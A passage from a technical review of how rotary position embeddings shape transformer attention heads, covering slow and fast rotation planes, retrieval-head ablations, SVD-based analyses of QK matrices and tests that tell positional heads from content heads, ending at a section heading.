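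Phi-1 has a context of 2,048 tokens and 16 rotated planes per head. Plane 12 turns at 0.001 radians per token, or 2.05 radians over the whole context, so φ has to exceed 4.17 for the match to end lower than it starts. With φ = 4.3 and lengths of 1, the match starts at −0.40, falls to −1 at about 1,160 tokens and ends at −0.63. With φ = 4.0, it would start at −0.65 and end higher, at −0.37.

In the Phi-1 head that Jonasson examined most closely, plane 12's contribution to the score starts at about −35 before the usual division by 8. It hardly changes over the first 50 tokens, so it acts like a constant added to every score, which the softmax cancels. At some distant offsets, the head's faster planes realign, and plane 12 lowers the scores there. Without it, the head would attend to tokens at those offsets. A slow plane can therefore suppress the false matches that fast planes create.

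The cutoff for Phi-1 lies between planes 10 and 11. Jonasson gives the total rotation of plane 10 as 6.38 radians, although 10000^(−20/32) × 2,048 is about 6.48. Both figures are above 2π (6.28), so plane 10 fails the test. Plane 11 turns by 3.64 radians and passes. In the data, the longest vectors become much longer between these same two planes.

Jonasson then tested the bounds on three models by looking for planes in which the average key is unusually long (above 6). He counted how many of these outliers are below the frequency cutoff and how many are above the angle bound.

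| Model | Planes below the cutoff, of all planes | Outliers | Outliers below the cutoff | Outliers above the angle bound | Same, with 0.1 radians of leeway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 31% | 634 | 97% | 88% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 28% | 1,242 | 95% | 72% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 28% | 640 | 92% | 66% | 84% |

The frequency bound does very well, since fewer than a third of the planes contain over 90% of the outliers. The angle bound is less exact. A third of DeepSeek's outliers fall outside it, though many do so by less than six degrees. DeepSeek's 640 outliers also come from only 40 distinct keys, because 16 query heads share each rotary key and the count repeats the key for each head.

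Jonasson lists DeepSeek's context length as 163,840 tokens, but with a base of 10,000, no plane would pass the frequency test at that length. The formula gives the table's 28% for a context length of 4,096 tokens, so the count presumably accounts for the slowed rotations that let the model handle longer texts.

The slow plane in Gemma's apostrophe head, which Barbero and colleagues describe as a semantic channel, also qualifies as a rotary offset feature under the same test. The angle from the usual query to the usual key in that plane is about 4.06 radians, and the bound for 8,192 tokens is about 3.98. Plane 12 in Phi-1 also separates a couple of tokens from the rest. In the head above, only the end-of-text marker at the start and the first line break, out of more than 800 tokens, had keys that matched the average query. Both became attention sinks, tokens that receive heavy attention from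 most queries.

### Very large values in queries and keys

In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) found the same concentration independently of Jonasson but interpreted it differently. For each head, they measured the size of every query and key dimension across all the tokens of a text. They call a dimension's value massive if it is more than five times the head's average.

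Massive values appeared in the slow planes of query and key vectors from the first layer on, at nearly the same dimensions in different heads, but never in value vectors. They appeared in Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and GPT-NeoX, which all use rotary embeddings, but not in GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT or Jamba, which don't. Jin and colleagues treat GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX as a controlled pair that differs only in positional encoding, but the two models were trained separately and differ in size. The evidence from all nine models is more convincing than that one comparison.

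To find out what the values do, Jin and colleagues replaced the largest entry of each query and key with an average value while the model read its prompt. As a control, they replaced the smallest entries instead. The results for Llama 3 8B, in percent correct, were:

| Task | Unchanged | Largest entries replaced | Smallest entries replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 76.9 | 4.0 | 77.4 |
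| Film review sentiment (IMDB) | 95.4 | 11.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding a password in a 128-token prompt | 100 | 9.0 | 100 |
| Facts about cities | 99.4 | 88.2 | 99.4 |
| Facts about sports | 95.0 | 74.5 | 94.5 |

Performance collapsed on tasks that depend on the prompt but declined much less on recall of facts learned in training. Jin and colleagues conclude that the slow planes hold "rich semantic content" and little positional information.

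The experiment doesn't establish this. Replacing the smallest entries is a weak control because they contribute almost nothing to any score. A better control would remove an equally large contribution from other planes. The 11% score on film reviews also suggests that the model had stopped producing usable answers, since guessing whether a review is positive or negative gives about 50%. Its perplexity on the reviews rose to about 80, and its output became highly repetitive. If the largest entries belong to rotary offset features, replacing them would also disturb how the head treats the first token and distant tokens, which could damage the same tasks without removing any semantic content.

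A plane carries content only if different tokens have different vectors in it, so long vectors alone don't show that it does. In Gemma's apostrophe head, all tokens except BOS have nearly the same query and nearly the same key in the slow plane. Their vectors are long but contain almost no information about token identity. To identify content planes, a researcher would have to measure how much the vectors vary between tokens after subtracting the average.

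### Do the slow planes carry content?

Bayram provides better evidence with a causal test on retrieval heads, which copy needed information from far back in the text. The test builds on an experiment by Chiang and Yogatama (2025), who found that removing the slow planes from retrieval heads damages long-context question answering, while removing the fast ones does not.

Bayram hid a sentence containing a random five-character passphrase in a long book passage and asked the model to repeat the passphrase. A head counted as a retrieval head if its highest attention weight often fell on the hidden sentence when the model was about to answer. Bayram then set some dimensions to zero in the 30 strongest retrieval heads of OLMo-2 7B and tested the model on 200 prompts of 4,096 tokens. The model had answered every prompt correctly before the change.

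| Dimensions removed per head (of 128) | Accuracy without the slowest | Accuracy without random ones |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.070 | 0.375 |

In Qwen2.5 7B, removing the 16 slowest-rotating dimensions from the top 30 retrieval heads reduced accuracy to 0.31. Removing the 16 fastest had no effect, nor did removing the 16 slowest from other heads in the same layers. Accuracy fell in all five models Bayram tested, including Gemma 2 and Mistral, but the size of the drop depended heavily on how many of the retrieval heads the experiment covered and how it identified them.

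By the frequency formula, OLMo-2's base of 500,000 means that its eight slowest planes turn by at most 0.04 radians over the whole prompt, which changes a match by less than 0.1%. These planes are effectively unrotated for these prompts, so they can't be suppressing distant tokens. They must either match content or separate special tokens, such as the first one, from the rest. Matching content is the more natural explanation for heads that have to find a passphrase, but Bayram's experiment doesn't rule out the other.

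Bayram also removed the 16 dimensions with the largest weights in W_Q, and recall stayed perfect. This doesn't necessarily contradict Jin and colleagues, who looked at large query values rather than large weights. A dimension can have ordinary weights and still produce very large query values if its weights align with a component common to all the residual-stream vectors.

Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, object to dividing planes into positional and semantic ones. They argue that a slow plane still changes the score with distance, only more gradually. In their account, training favours the planes whose speed suits the distances over which information is useful. A plane ranks distances unambiguously only for the first half turn, or π/ω tokens. If the useful information extends back W tokens, the fastest plane that covers that range has ω = π/W, and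 this plane separates the distances best.

They tested this on sequences of 4,096 noisy numbers, divided into blocks whose underlying value stayed constant. A small two-layer model always had to retrieve the number that appeared 16 positions earlier. As the blocks grew from 32 to 2,048 numbers, the model's average frequency fell roughly as 3.02 divided by the block length, where the predicted constant was π. Models with 12 layers also shifted to slower planes when trained on maths problems that needed more steps. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the planes had nearly equal strength before training, but afterwards the strength was concentrated in the low-frequency planes, with little difference between two kinds of prompt.

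The prediction fits Phi-1 surprisingly well. If useful information can be anywhere in the 2,048-token context, the fastest plane that completes no more than half a turn over that range is plane 12, where Jonasson found the main band of long vectors. But this is a single case, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that natural language should favour one frequency, because it has dependencies at many distances. Their theory also assumes that a plane's purpose is to separate distances, so we can't use it to determine whether OLMo-2's nearly motionless planes, which separate hardly any distances within 4,096 tokens, match content.

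*AdaRoPE* (2026) similarly reports that, in a one-layer model with a single head, the planes the head used depended on how far back it had to look. The head used only a few of its planes until the frequencies were learned instead of fixed, which increased both the number of planes it used and its accuracy. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia and Salas, 2025) reports that in full-size models, whether a head attends by position or by content corresponds closely to the frequencies it uses.

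Engineers use differences between planes to save computation. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) uses the slow planes of retrieval heads to choose which tokens get full attention. *FASA* (2026) proposes that a small subset of planes picks out relevant tokens, while the rest mainly favour recent tokens and attention sinks. The claim about sinks conflicts with Gemma's apostrophe head and Phi-1's plane 12, where the preference for sink tokens sits in a slow plane with some of the longest vectors. FASA's approximation could still work well even if its description of the individual planes is wrong.

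The most direct evidence that heads depend on particular speeds comes from slowing all the planes. Position interpolation, a method for extending a model to longer texts, divides every frequency by the same factor. In the ω = 1 plane of our previous-token head, the key is one radian ahead of the query. If we halve the speed, the score becomes cos(Δ/2 − 1), and the head prefers the token two back. Wu and colleagues saw this shift in a small model that had learned to attend to the middle of a sequence of eight pairs. Given sixteen pairs, the model still attended the same number of tokens back, but halving the frequencies made it attend to the middle of the longer sequence.

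That shift helps when the useful distances grow with the text and hurts when they don't. On long lists of arithmetic problems, Llama-2-7B with slowed planes kept some accuracy beyond its 4,096-token limit, but it became less accurate at shorter lengths, where it had previously done well. Each problem still needed precise alignment between nearby digits, and slowing the planes had made that alignment less precise. According to *WavePrune*, some other extension methods preserve this local precision by leaving the fast planes unchanged when they adjust the frequencies.

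## Reading rotary attention heads from their weights

The usual tools of weight-based analysis work on one matrix at a time, but a rotary head has a different QK matrix for every offset. O'Desky's eigenvalue method and a table of scores for every pair of tokens both use a single W_QK. Singular value decomposition (SVD), another common tool, writes a matrix as a sum of modes. For a QK matrix, each mode has a direction that the head reads on the query side, a direction that it reads on the key side, and a singular value that gives the strength of the match between them. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) lists several recent studies that apply SVD to QK and OV matrices. An ordinary rotary head still has a single OV matrix, but a result for one of its QK matrices may not describe the head.

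In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) give a reason to apply SVD to attention heads. They trained a toy model that stores 20 features (directions that stand for concepts) in 10 dimensions, with a head that had to attend whenever one feature was in the query and another was in the key. The trained head's QK matrix had one large singular value, and its two singular vectors lined up with the two features. The alignment also held with 20 pairs of features, and they proved that it should arise under fairly general conditions. If it holds in real models, an analyst can treat a head's singular vectors as candidate features.

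The toy head's target depends on the features but not on the distance between the tokens. With rotation, the alignment can fail. For example, in the ω = 1 plane of the earlier rotary head whose query comes from a noun, adjective keys are one radian ahead of the query and article keys are two radians ahead.

| Key | Score at Δ = 0 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
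| Article | −0.42 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

At a noun, the head attends to adjectives one token back and articles two tokens back. The SVD of the Δ = 0 matrix has one mode, with query direction "noun" and key direction 0.79 times "adjective" minus 0.61 times "article". An analyst reading this mode would conclude that the head attends more to adjectives and less to articles, whatever their position.

Franco and colleagues also found evidence of alignment in two real model families, GPT-2 and Pythia. Pythia uses rotary embeddings, but it rotates only a quarter of each query and key vector, so the rest matches the same way at every offset. Models that rotate the whole vector, like Llama 2, are a harder test.

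### The matrix at offset zero as a stand-in

The simplest response is to analyse the Δ = 0 matrix anyway. Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, do this to find modes that a head could lose without harm:

1. They compute the SVD of W_QK, which for a rotary head is the matrix at Δ = 0.
2. They run the model on calibration texts and measure how much the residual-stream vectors vary from token to token along each mode's query and key directions.
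3. They multiply the singular value by the geometric mean of the two variances. The result is the mode's importance.
4. They keep the smallest set of modes that holds a chosen share of the total importance (90% in most of their tests) and drop the rest without retraining.

The variances matter because a mode with a large singular value can have no effect on attention. If every key has the same value along a mode, the mode adds the same number to all of a query's scores, which the softmax cancels. In RoBERTa-base, which has learned position vectors, Sanyal and colleagues dropped modes from four middle layers. The score on a question-answering test fell from 70.8 to 20.7 when they ranked the modes by singular value alone, and to 59.8 when they included the variances.

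In a rotary head, a constant mode acts as a distance bias instead of cancelling, because its contribution is the same for every pair of tokens at a given offset but changes with the offset. Sanyal and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that dropping such a mode removes at most a positional bias, never information about content. That may be acceptable for compression, but the positional bias is the whole function of a previous-token head.

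We can check this with the one-plane head from before, in which every key is one radian ahead of every query and their lengths multiply to 3. The query is at "cat" in "the dog chased the cat".

| Key position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | the | dog | chased | the | cat |
| Offset Δ | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention weight in the rotary head | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
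| Using the Δ = 0 matrix at every offset | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Splitting the Δ = 0 matrix by SVD, then rotating | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

The Δ = 0 matrix gives every token the same score, so on its own it describes a head with no preference among tokens. The variances along its only mode are zero, so the method would assign that mode no importance.

The last row shows a second problem, which affects the model even if no modes are dropped. In the formulas of Sanyal and colleagues, the new projections express each query and key as a list of mode values, which the model then rotates in pairs as usual. Rotating pairs of modes is not the same as rotating the original planes, because the rotation planes are a preferred basis. In our example, the SVD keeps the strength of the match at Δ = 0 but loses the one-radian angle between query and key. The score becomes 1.62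 cos Δ, so the previous-token head now prefers the current token. Sanyal and colleagues say elsewhere that the rotation happens in the head's original coordinates. That would avoid the problem, but it is inconsistent with the new projections as they define them.

Another argument for using the Δ = 0 matrix as a stand-in for other distances is that rotation happens after W_Q and W_K, so it can't make a head read a residual-stream direction that those matrices ignore. This is correct, but how strongly the head matches the directions it does read still depends on distance. Suppose a head attends three tokens back in a plane with ω = 0.5. Before rotation, its keys are 1.5 radians ahead of its queries, so the match is 1 at Δ = 3 but only 0.07 at Δ = 0, and the Δ = 0 matrix contains almost none of it.

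The other argument is that rotation preserves length, so the bound on the error from dropping modes is the same at every distance. This is also true if the rotation happens in the original coordinates. But the bound can still be large compared with the gaps between scores.

Their evidence comes from Llama-2-7B, where they compared four layers that the method marked as safe to cut with four that it didn't.

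| Test | Unchanged | Layers 8–11 cut (marked as safe) | Layers 4–7 cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText-2 (lower is better) | 5.47 | 5.58 | 8.11 |
| Accuracy on MMLU exam questions | 45.3% | 44.7% | 40.9% |

Sanyal and colleagues reason that a stand-in that failed under rotation would have damaged both groups of layers. But we would see the same contrast if layers 4 to 7 rely more on position because they contain more heads that attend to nearby tokens. The experiment doesn't break the results down by head, so it can't rule this out. On a third test, TruthfulQA, the score for overlap with reference answers fell from 0.536 to 0.495 even when they cut the "safe" layers.

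The method is therefore reasonable for estimating how much of a head's capacity goes unused, but not for determining what a rotary head attends to. To fix this, Sanyal and colleagues suggest either selecting complete rotation planes or decomposing the whole family of matrices, but they leave both to future work.

### One number for the whole family

Bento uses every offset, or at least a sample of them, and reduces the family to a single number for each head:

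ρ = average over Δ of ‖W_QK(Δ) − W_QK(0)‖² / ‖W_QK(0)‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and Δ takes the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length. A head whose matrix never changes has ρ = 0. The calculation uses no text, and it gives the same result for any two sets of weights that differ only by the rescalings and rotations that rotary attention allows.

It's easiest to see what ρ measures in a head with one plane. Rotating the vector (1, 0) by an angle θ changes its coordinates by cos θ − 1 and sin θ. The squares of these changes add up to 2 − 2 cos θ. If W_Q reads two perpendicular and equally strong directions for the plane, the ratio in the formula is therefore exactly

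2 − 2 cos(ωΔ)

This is 0 when the plane hasn't turned, 4 after half a turn, and 2 on average over full turns. With a context of 2,048 tokens, the resulting values of ρ are:

| Frequency ω of the head's only plane | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 2.03 | 1.18 | 1.03 | 0.35 | 0.005 |

A head with several planes gets a mixture of these factors, so a low ρ largely means that the head's weights are concentrated in slow planes. Since a match in a slow plane persists at long distances, we would expect induction heads to have a low ρ. Bento found that they do. He scored every head on repeated random sequences in four models and compared the induction scores with ρ.

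| Model | Rank correlation between ρ and induction score | Where the ten strongest induction heads fall |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | Lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | Lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | Lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | Lowest 30% |

These correlations are strong for a statistic that uses no data, but ρ only narrows the search for induction heads. The lowest 30% of Mistral's 1,024 heads is about 307 heads, which an analyst would still have to search to find the ten they want. Bento also doesn't compare ρ with simpler statistics that might work as well, such as the share of a head's weight in its slowest planes.

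Bento says that ρ measures "capacity, not usage". A head with a high ρ could respond to distance but may not do so on a particular text. A head with ρ = 0 can't respond to distance at any of the sampled offsets, whatever the text. This guarantee applies only at exactly zero, and a head that rotates all its dimensions has ρ = 0 only if its QK matrix is trivial. The formula counts every direction in the residual stream equally, so the scores of a head with a low but nonzero ρ can still change a lot with distance if the vectors it receives are very large along a few directions that it reads in a fast plane.

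A low ρ also doesn't show that a head matches content. The slow planes in Phi-1 that lower the scores of distant tokens have a positional role, but a head that used only such a plane, at ω = 0.001, would have a ρ of about 0.35. A high ρ is hard to interpret too, because the Δ = 0 matrix is in the denominator. The one-plane previous-token head has a ρ of about 2.2, while the head that attends three tokens back at ω = 0.5 has a ρ of about 98 because its match at Δ = 0 is nearly zero. Both heads are purely positional, and the ratio between their scores has no obvious meaning. Rank correlations are less sensitive to this problem than the raw values are.

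Bento notes another weakness of ρ. Adding a constant to all of a query's scores changes ρ but not the attention weights. He expects weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, to keep such constants small. The problem could matter most in slow planes, which barely rotate. A component that all keys share in such a plane adds almost the same amount to every score, so it has little effect on attention, but it increases the denominator and lowers ρ.

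Bento tried YaRN on Mistral-7B with a factor of four, applying its slower rotations either to all heads or only to the half with the highest ρ.

| Version | Perplexity at 512 tokens | Perplexity at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7.63 | 5.44 |
| YaRN on all heads | 19.37 | 162.96 |
| YaRN on the half with the highest ρ | 12.92 | 130.34 |

The selective version degrades the model less, but we would expect that because it changes half as many heads. A fair test would compare it with changing a random half, or the half with the lowest ρ. Both texts were also short enough for the model to handle without YaRN, so the unchanged model did best in both columns. Bento presents the test as a preliminary proof of concept, and it doesn't yet show that choosing heads by ρ selects the right ones.

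### Weight components with an offset between them

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) keep the full dependence on offset in their study of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into many subcomponents. A subcomponent of W_Q reads one direction r from the residual stream and writes one vector u into the query, and a subcomponent of W_K reads a direction s and writes a vector w into the key.

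A training procedure finds the pieces by requiring that they add up to the original matrix, that the model need only a few of them on any given input, and that the output stay nearly the same when the others are removed in any combination. To enforce the last requirement, the procedure searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

For one head, the QK matrix at offset Δ is then a sum over all pairs of query and key subcomponents:

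W_QK(Δ) = Σ r_c [u_cᵀ R(−Δ) w_c′] s_c′ᵀ

The bracket is a single number for each offset, and it is the only part that depends on distance. Each pair therefore has two fixed directions, which determine the tokens it responds to, and one curve, which determines how the response changes with distance. The head in the noun example can be described this way, with one query piece for nouns, a key piece for adjectives with the curve cos(Δ − 1), and a key piece for articles with the curve cos(Δ − 2).

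Bushnaq and colleagues turn the bracket into two measurements:

- **Static interaction strength** is the bracket multiplied by the lengths of r and s. The weights alone don't settle its sign, since a piece can respond to its direction or to the opposite one. The team therefore takes the average sign of each piece's activation on tokens where the piece matters, which they admit is a slight cheat. They then standardize the values within each head, because scores in different heads go through separate softmaxes.
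- **Data-dependent interaction strength** multiplies the bracket by how strongly r is present at the actual query token and s at the actual key token. Adding this up over all the pairs gives the head's attention score, apart from any remainder that the decomposition leaves out.

The second layer (layer 1, counting from zero) has 15 active subcomponents in W_Q and 48 in W_K, which makes 720 pairs. Some of the curves change strongly with distance, while others are nearly flat.

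The first case study is previous-token attention. Head 1.1 puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several other heads in the layer also attend there. The largest query piece in the layer, number 316, matters on 96.7% of tokens, and the largest key piece, number 329, matters on 99.8%. In several heads, including 1.1, the interaction between these two pieces is strongest at short distances and weak or negative further back.

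Because both pieces are active on nearly every token, the pair depends very little on content. It plays much the same role as the match between a head's average query and average key, which Jonasson used to measure positional preference in Phi-1. Here the training procedure produced the term without being designed to look for averages.

Two interventions support this reading. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed query piece 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect. In a second analysis, they removed only the 316–329 interaction from the scores on individual prompts, and attention to recent tokens disappeared. This is better evidence that the pair produces the behaviour, because removing piece 316 entirely also removes its interactions with other key pieces.

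Several heads carry forward information about recent tokens, so studying only head 1.1 would miss part of the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues checked whether these heads copy the same information. They found that the parts of the residual stream the OV circuits read from overlap about as much as expected by chance, or slightly less. They suggest that using several heads lets the layer carry forward more information about recent tokens than one head could, although they describe this evidence as weak.

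Query piece 316 also interacts with key piece 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words such as "the" and "and". This interaction is strongest at longer distances, so the query piece favours nearby tokens in general and syntactic boundaries further back. A T5 or ALiBi bias can't make the preferred distance depend on the key's content like this within one head. Head 1.4 attends to boundaries many tokens back, while head 1.2 attends to them only slightly and only when they are very recent.

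Of the methods here, this one gives the most complete account of a rotary head, but it isn't purely weight-based, because finding the pieces and fixing their signs both require training on text. A static curve also can't show which token gets the most attention after the softmax, since that depends on all the other pairs active on the text. The case studies come from one layer of a very small model, so we don't know whether 720 pairs would become many thousands of less readable ones in a model with billions of parameters.

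### Feature pairs at their actual positions

Studying one prompt at a time mostly avoids the problem of many matrices, because each query-key pair has a known offset and only one matrix applies to it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed such a method, QK attribution, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They first train sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few recurring features plus a constant and an error. The attention score then expands into a sum of terms, one for each pairing of a query-side feature with a key-side feature, and the analyst lists the largest terms.

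Kamath and colleagues describe the method for attention without rotation. In a footnote they point out that rotary embeddings change the linear transformation with position, so that scores depend on positional information that isn't in the residual stream. They expect the basic approach to extend to all the common designs. For rotary attention the change is simple in principle:

score(i, j) = Σ f_aᵀ W_QK(i − j) g_b

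where f_a and g_b are the parts of the residual-stream vectors at the query and the key. One detail is easy to get wrong. Without rotation, the term that pairs the query's constant with the key's constant is the same for every key, so an analyst can ignore it. With rotation, that term changes with distance and is a pure distance bias. In a previous-token head it could be the most important term of all.

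Their analysis of an induction example leaves out position. Claude 3.5 Haiku reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and predicts "Sally". The heads that attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" score names highly in general, and also score names of aunts and uncles highly. When the team suppressed the key-side features for names of aunts and uncles in roughly 3% to 10% of the heads, the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names.

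An earlier step has to move the information that "Aunt" came before the first "Sally" to that "Sally" token, and a previous-token head normally does this. Kamath and colleagues found that the scores of the heads involved came mostly from first-name features in the query matching title features ("Aunt", "Mr.") in the key. That explains why "Sally" attends to a title, but not why it attends to the nearest one. If "Mr." had appeared 30 tokens earlier, the same features would have matched there too. The researchers acknowledge that position probably matters here and leave the question for future work. Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's positional scheme, so we can't estimate how much position contributes.

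An analyst could test this by computing the rotary version of the first-name and title term at Δ = 1 and Δ = 30 with the same features. If the term falls sharply, the match depends on distance. Otherwise, the preference for the nearest title must come from another term or another head.

The method also explains attention scores but not attention weights, which also depend on the tokens that a head suppresses. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the negative terms at every position by hand, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. The larger limitation is that each explanation covers only one prompt. A head that seems to find titles in the "Aunt Sally" text may do something else in another, and the team says it generally expects this.

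### Keys before and after rotation

An analyst who uses activations also has to choose whether to record the keys before or after the model rotates them. Rotation doesn't change any key's length, but it changes how the keys are arranged relative to each other. Suppose all of a head's keys lie along one line in the ω = 1 plane. Before rotation, a single direction accounts for all of their variation. After rotation, each key has turned by an angle set by its position, so the keys are spread around the origin and two directions each account for about half of the variation. An analyst who looked only at the rotated keys might conclude that the head stores two features when it stores one.

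Measurements on real models show the same effect. In *Tensor Decomposition of Transformer Key-Value Caches*, Krishnan and Schulz (2026) compressed the keys of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B for texts of 1,024 tokens. With the same storage, rotated keys had 41% to 64% higher error than unrotated ones. In Mistral, the eight strongest patterns across tokens held 82.5% of the keys' energy (the sum of their squared values) before rotation and 65.3% after. The corresponding share across the keys' dimensions fell less, from 38.9% to 33.2%.

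Balasubramanian (2026), in *All Routes Lead to Collapse*, compared keys before and after rotation in five Pythia models, using 128-token texts. Rotation roughly halved the share of variation along the strongest direction but only slightly reduced the share along the top eight. The second drop may be small partly because these models rotate only part of each key and because the slow planes barely turn in 128 tokens.

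Unrotated keys are usually better for studying content, because two keys computed from the same residual-stream vector are identical at any position. But their dot products with unrotated queries equal the model's scores only at Δ = 0. Rotated vectors give the right scores if the analyst rotates both the query and the key. Suppose the previous-token head has its query at position 1,001 and its key at position 1,000. The true match is 1. Leaving both vectors unrotated gives 0.54, and rotating only the key, which the model never does, gives −0.39.

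## Telling positional heads from content heads by their behaviour

A rotary head's weights, and measures computed from them such as Bento's ρ, show how the head could respond to position, but not whether it does so on a given text. Urrutia and Salas test this by rearranging the text and observing where the attention goes. When tokens before the query swap places, a positional head keeps attending to the same positions, while a content head, which they call "symbolic", attends to the same tokens in their new positions.

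### The two scores

Fix one query and let s(x, j) be the attention score it gives to a residual-stream vector x standing at position j. The head acts positionally on that text if any earlier token would get the same score in place j, and symbolically if each token would keep its score in any earlier place:

positional: s(x_k, j) = s(x_j, j) for all earlier j and k

symbolic: s(x_j, k) = s(x_j, j) for all earlier j and k

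Real heads only come close to either, so Urrutia and Salas measure the degree:

1. Divide the text into m blocks and average the attention weights within each, which gives d₁, …, d_m.
2. Swap blocks i and j, and record the new averages d′ᵢ and d′ⱼ at the same two places.
3. The positional score for this swap is the cosine similarity between (d′ᵢ, d′ⱼ) and (dᵢ, dⱼ). The symbolic score is the cosine similarity between (d′ᵢ, d′ⱼ) and (dⱼ, dᵢ).
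4. Average each score over all swaps. The swaps get softmax weights based on |dᵢ − dⱼ|/τ, where the analyst chooses the temperature τ.

In the four-token sequence "the big dog barked", a head that attends to the previous token and a head that attends to nouns both attend from "barked" to "dog". If we swap "big" and "dog", the first head attends to "big" and the second still attends to "dog".

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (query) |
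|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads, "the big dog barked" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Previous-token head, "the dog big barked" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Noun head, "the dog big barked" | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The previous-token head's weights at positions 2 and 3 are (0.05, 0.80) both before and after the swap, so its positional score is 1. Its symbolic score is the cosine between (0.05, 0.80) and (0.80, 0.05), which is 0.12. The noun head has a positional score of 0.12 and a symbolic score of 1.

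Swapping "the" and "big" is uninformative because both have a weight of 0.05 and every cosine is 1. Step 4 discounts such swaps. With τ = 0.1, the previous-token head's overall symbolic score is 0.12, but weighting all three swaps equally would raise it to 0.42.

### Uniform attention and the exclusion principle

A head that gives every token the same weight scores 1 on both measures, because after a swap, attention that stays in place looks the same as attention that moves with the tokens.

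Urrutia and Salas prove that this is the only way to be both. Their exclusion principle covers the scores before the softmax, for all keys except the query's own:

variance of the scores ≤ P + S

P is the average squared change in a score when a random earlier token replaces the token at a place, and S is the average squared change when a token moves to a random earlier place. We can get from the score of "big" at place 2 to the score of "dog" at place 3 in two steps, by replacing "big" with "dog" and then moving "dog" to place 3. If neither kind of step ever changes a score much, all the scores are nearly equal.

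The cosine scores don't exclude each other as sharply. If a purely positional head gives one block twice as much attention as another, its symbolic score for that swap is 0.8, and if it gives five times as much, the score is 0.38. A high symbolic score therefore doesn't rule out a positional head unless the head's attention is concentrated on one block.

### What exactly moves

The formal definition involves moving whole residual-stream vectors, which can contain position information. In GPT-2, the position vectors are already part of x, so the score formula has no separate position term. Under this definition, every GPT-2 head is therefore symbolic on every text, including previous-token heads. Swapping the tokens in the prompt and rerunning the model classifies first-layer heads sensibly, because the position vectors stay in place.

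Swapping prompt tokens can also mislead when the head is an induction head. In "the dog chased the", the head attends to "dog". Swapping the first two tokens gives "dog the chased the", and the head now attends to "chased", which was not part of the swap. If the weights at the swapped positions go from (0.05, 0.85) to (0.05, 0.05), both scores are 0.75, which looks like diffuse attention even though the head is still sharply focused on one token. Moving larger blocks avoids this as long as each token keeps its predecessor.

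When the swaps are made in the prompt, the test classifies a previous-token head correctly, but it classifies an induction head correctly only if the swaps preserve the pairs that head relies on.

### Pretrained models

Urrutia and Salas used prompts where this condition mostly holds. Each prompt lists 256 sentences such as "Alice likes the color Red" and ends with a question about one person. Each sentence is a block, and each swap exchanges two of nine evenly spaced blocks.

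In Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 heads, early layers tended to have high positional scores and late layers high symbolic scores. The two scores were negatively correlated across heads. Symbolic behaviour dominated when the question was about the first sentence, but positional behaviour gradually became dominant as the relevant sentence moved towards the end, so labelling a head from a single prompt can be misleading.

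*Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations* (2026) supports this with separate evidence. It matched the attention patterns of three models to simple shapes on 20 passages. Heads with the typical attention-sink shape kept their usual label on 96% to 99% of passages, while other heads did so on only 64% to 74%.

To connect behaviour with rotation frequency, Urrutia and Salas treated each rotation plane as a small head and scored it separately. Across all heads and layers, slowly rotating planes behaved symbolically and moderately fast ones positionally. Urrutia and Salas report similar analyses for two Llama 3.2 models and two Qwen2 models. Their work extends the account that Barbero and colleagues based on a few heads in Gemma 7B.

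The fastest planes scored high on both measures, so their attention was nearly uniform. Averaging over sentences may explain part of this. A sentence in these prompts is about six tokens long, and a plane with ω = 1 completes a turn in 6.3 tokens, so the average would flatten most of that plane's variation. A plane with short queries and keys would also look uniform, and in the most closely examined head, the keys had most of their length in the slowest planes.

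In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) instead measures how much attention each head gives to a fixed list of targets, such as the previous token or the token after an earlier copy. Xu assigns a head to a class if it gives the target at least 30 times the attention that a head attending uniformly would. Xu then disables the selected heads and compares the damage with that from disabling random heads in the same layers. The swap test has no such causal check, but it doesn't need a list of targets. A head that attends a variable number of places back would match none of Xu's six standard classes.

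### The number task and the letter task

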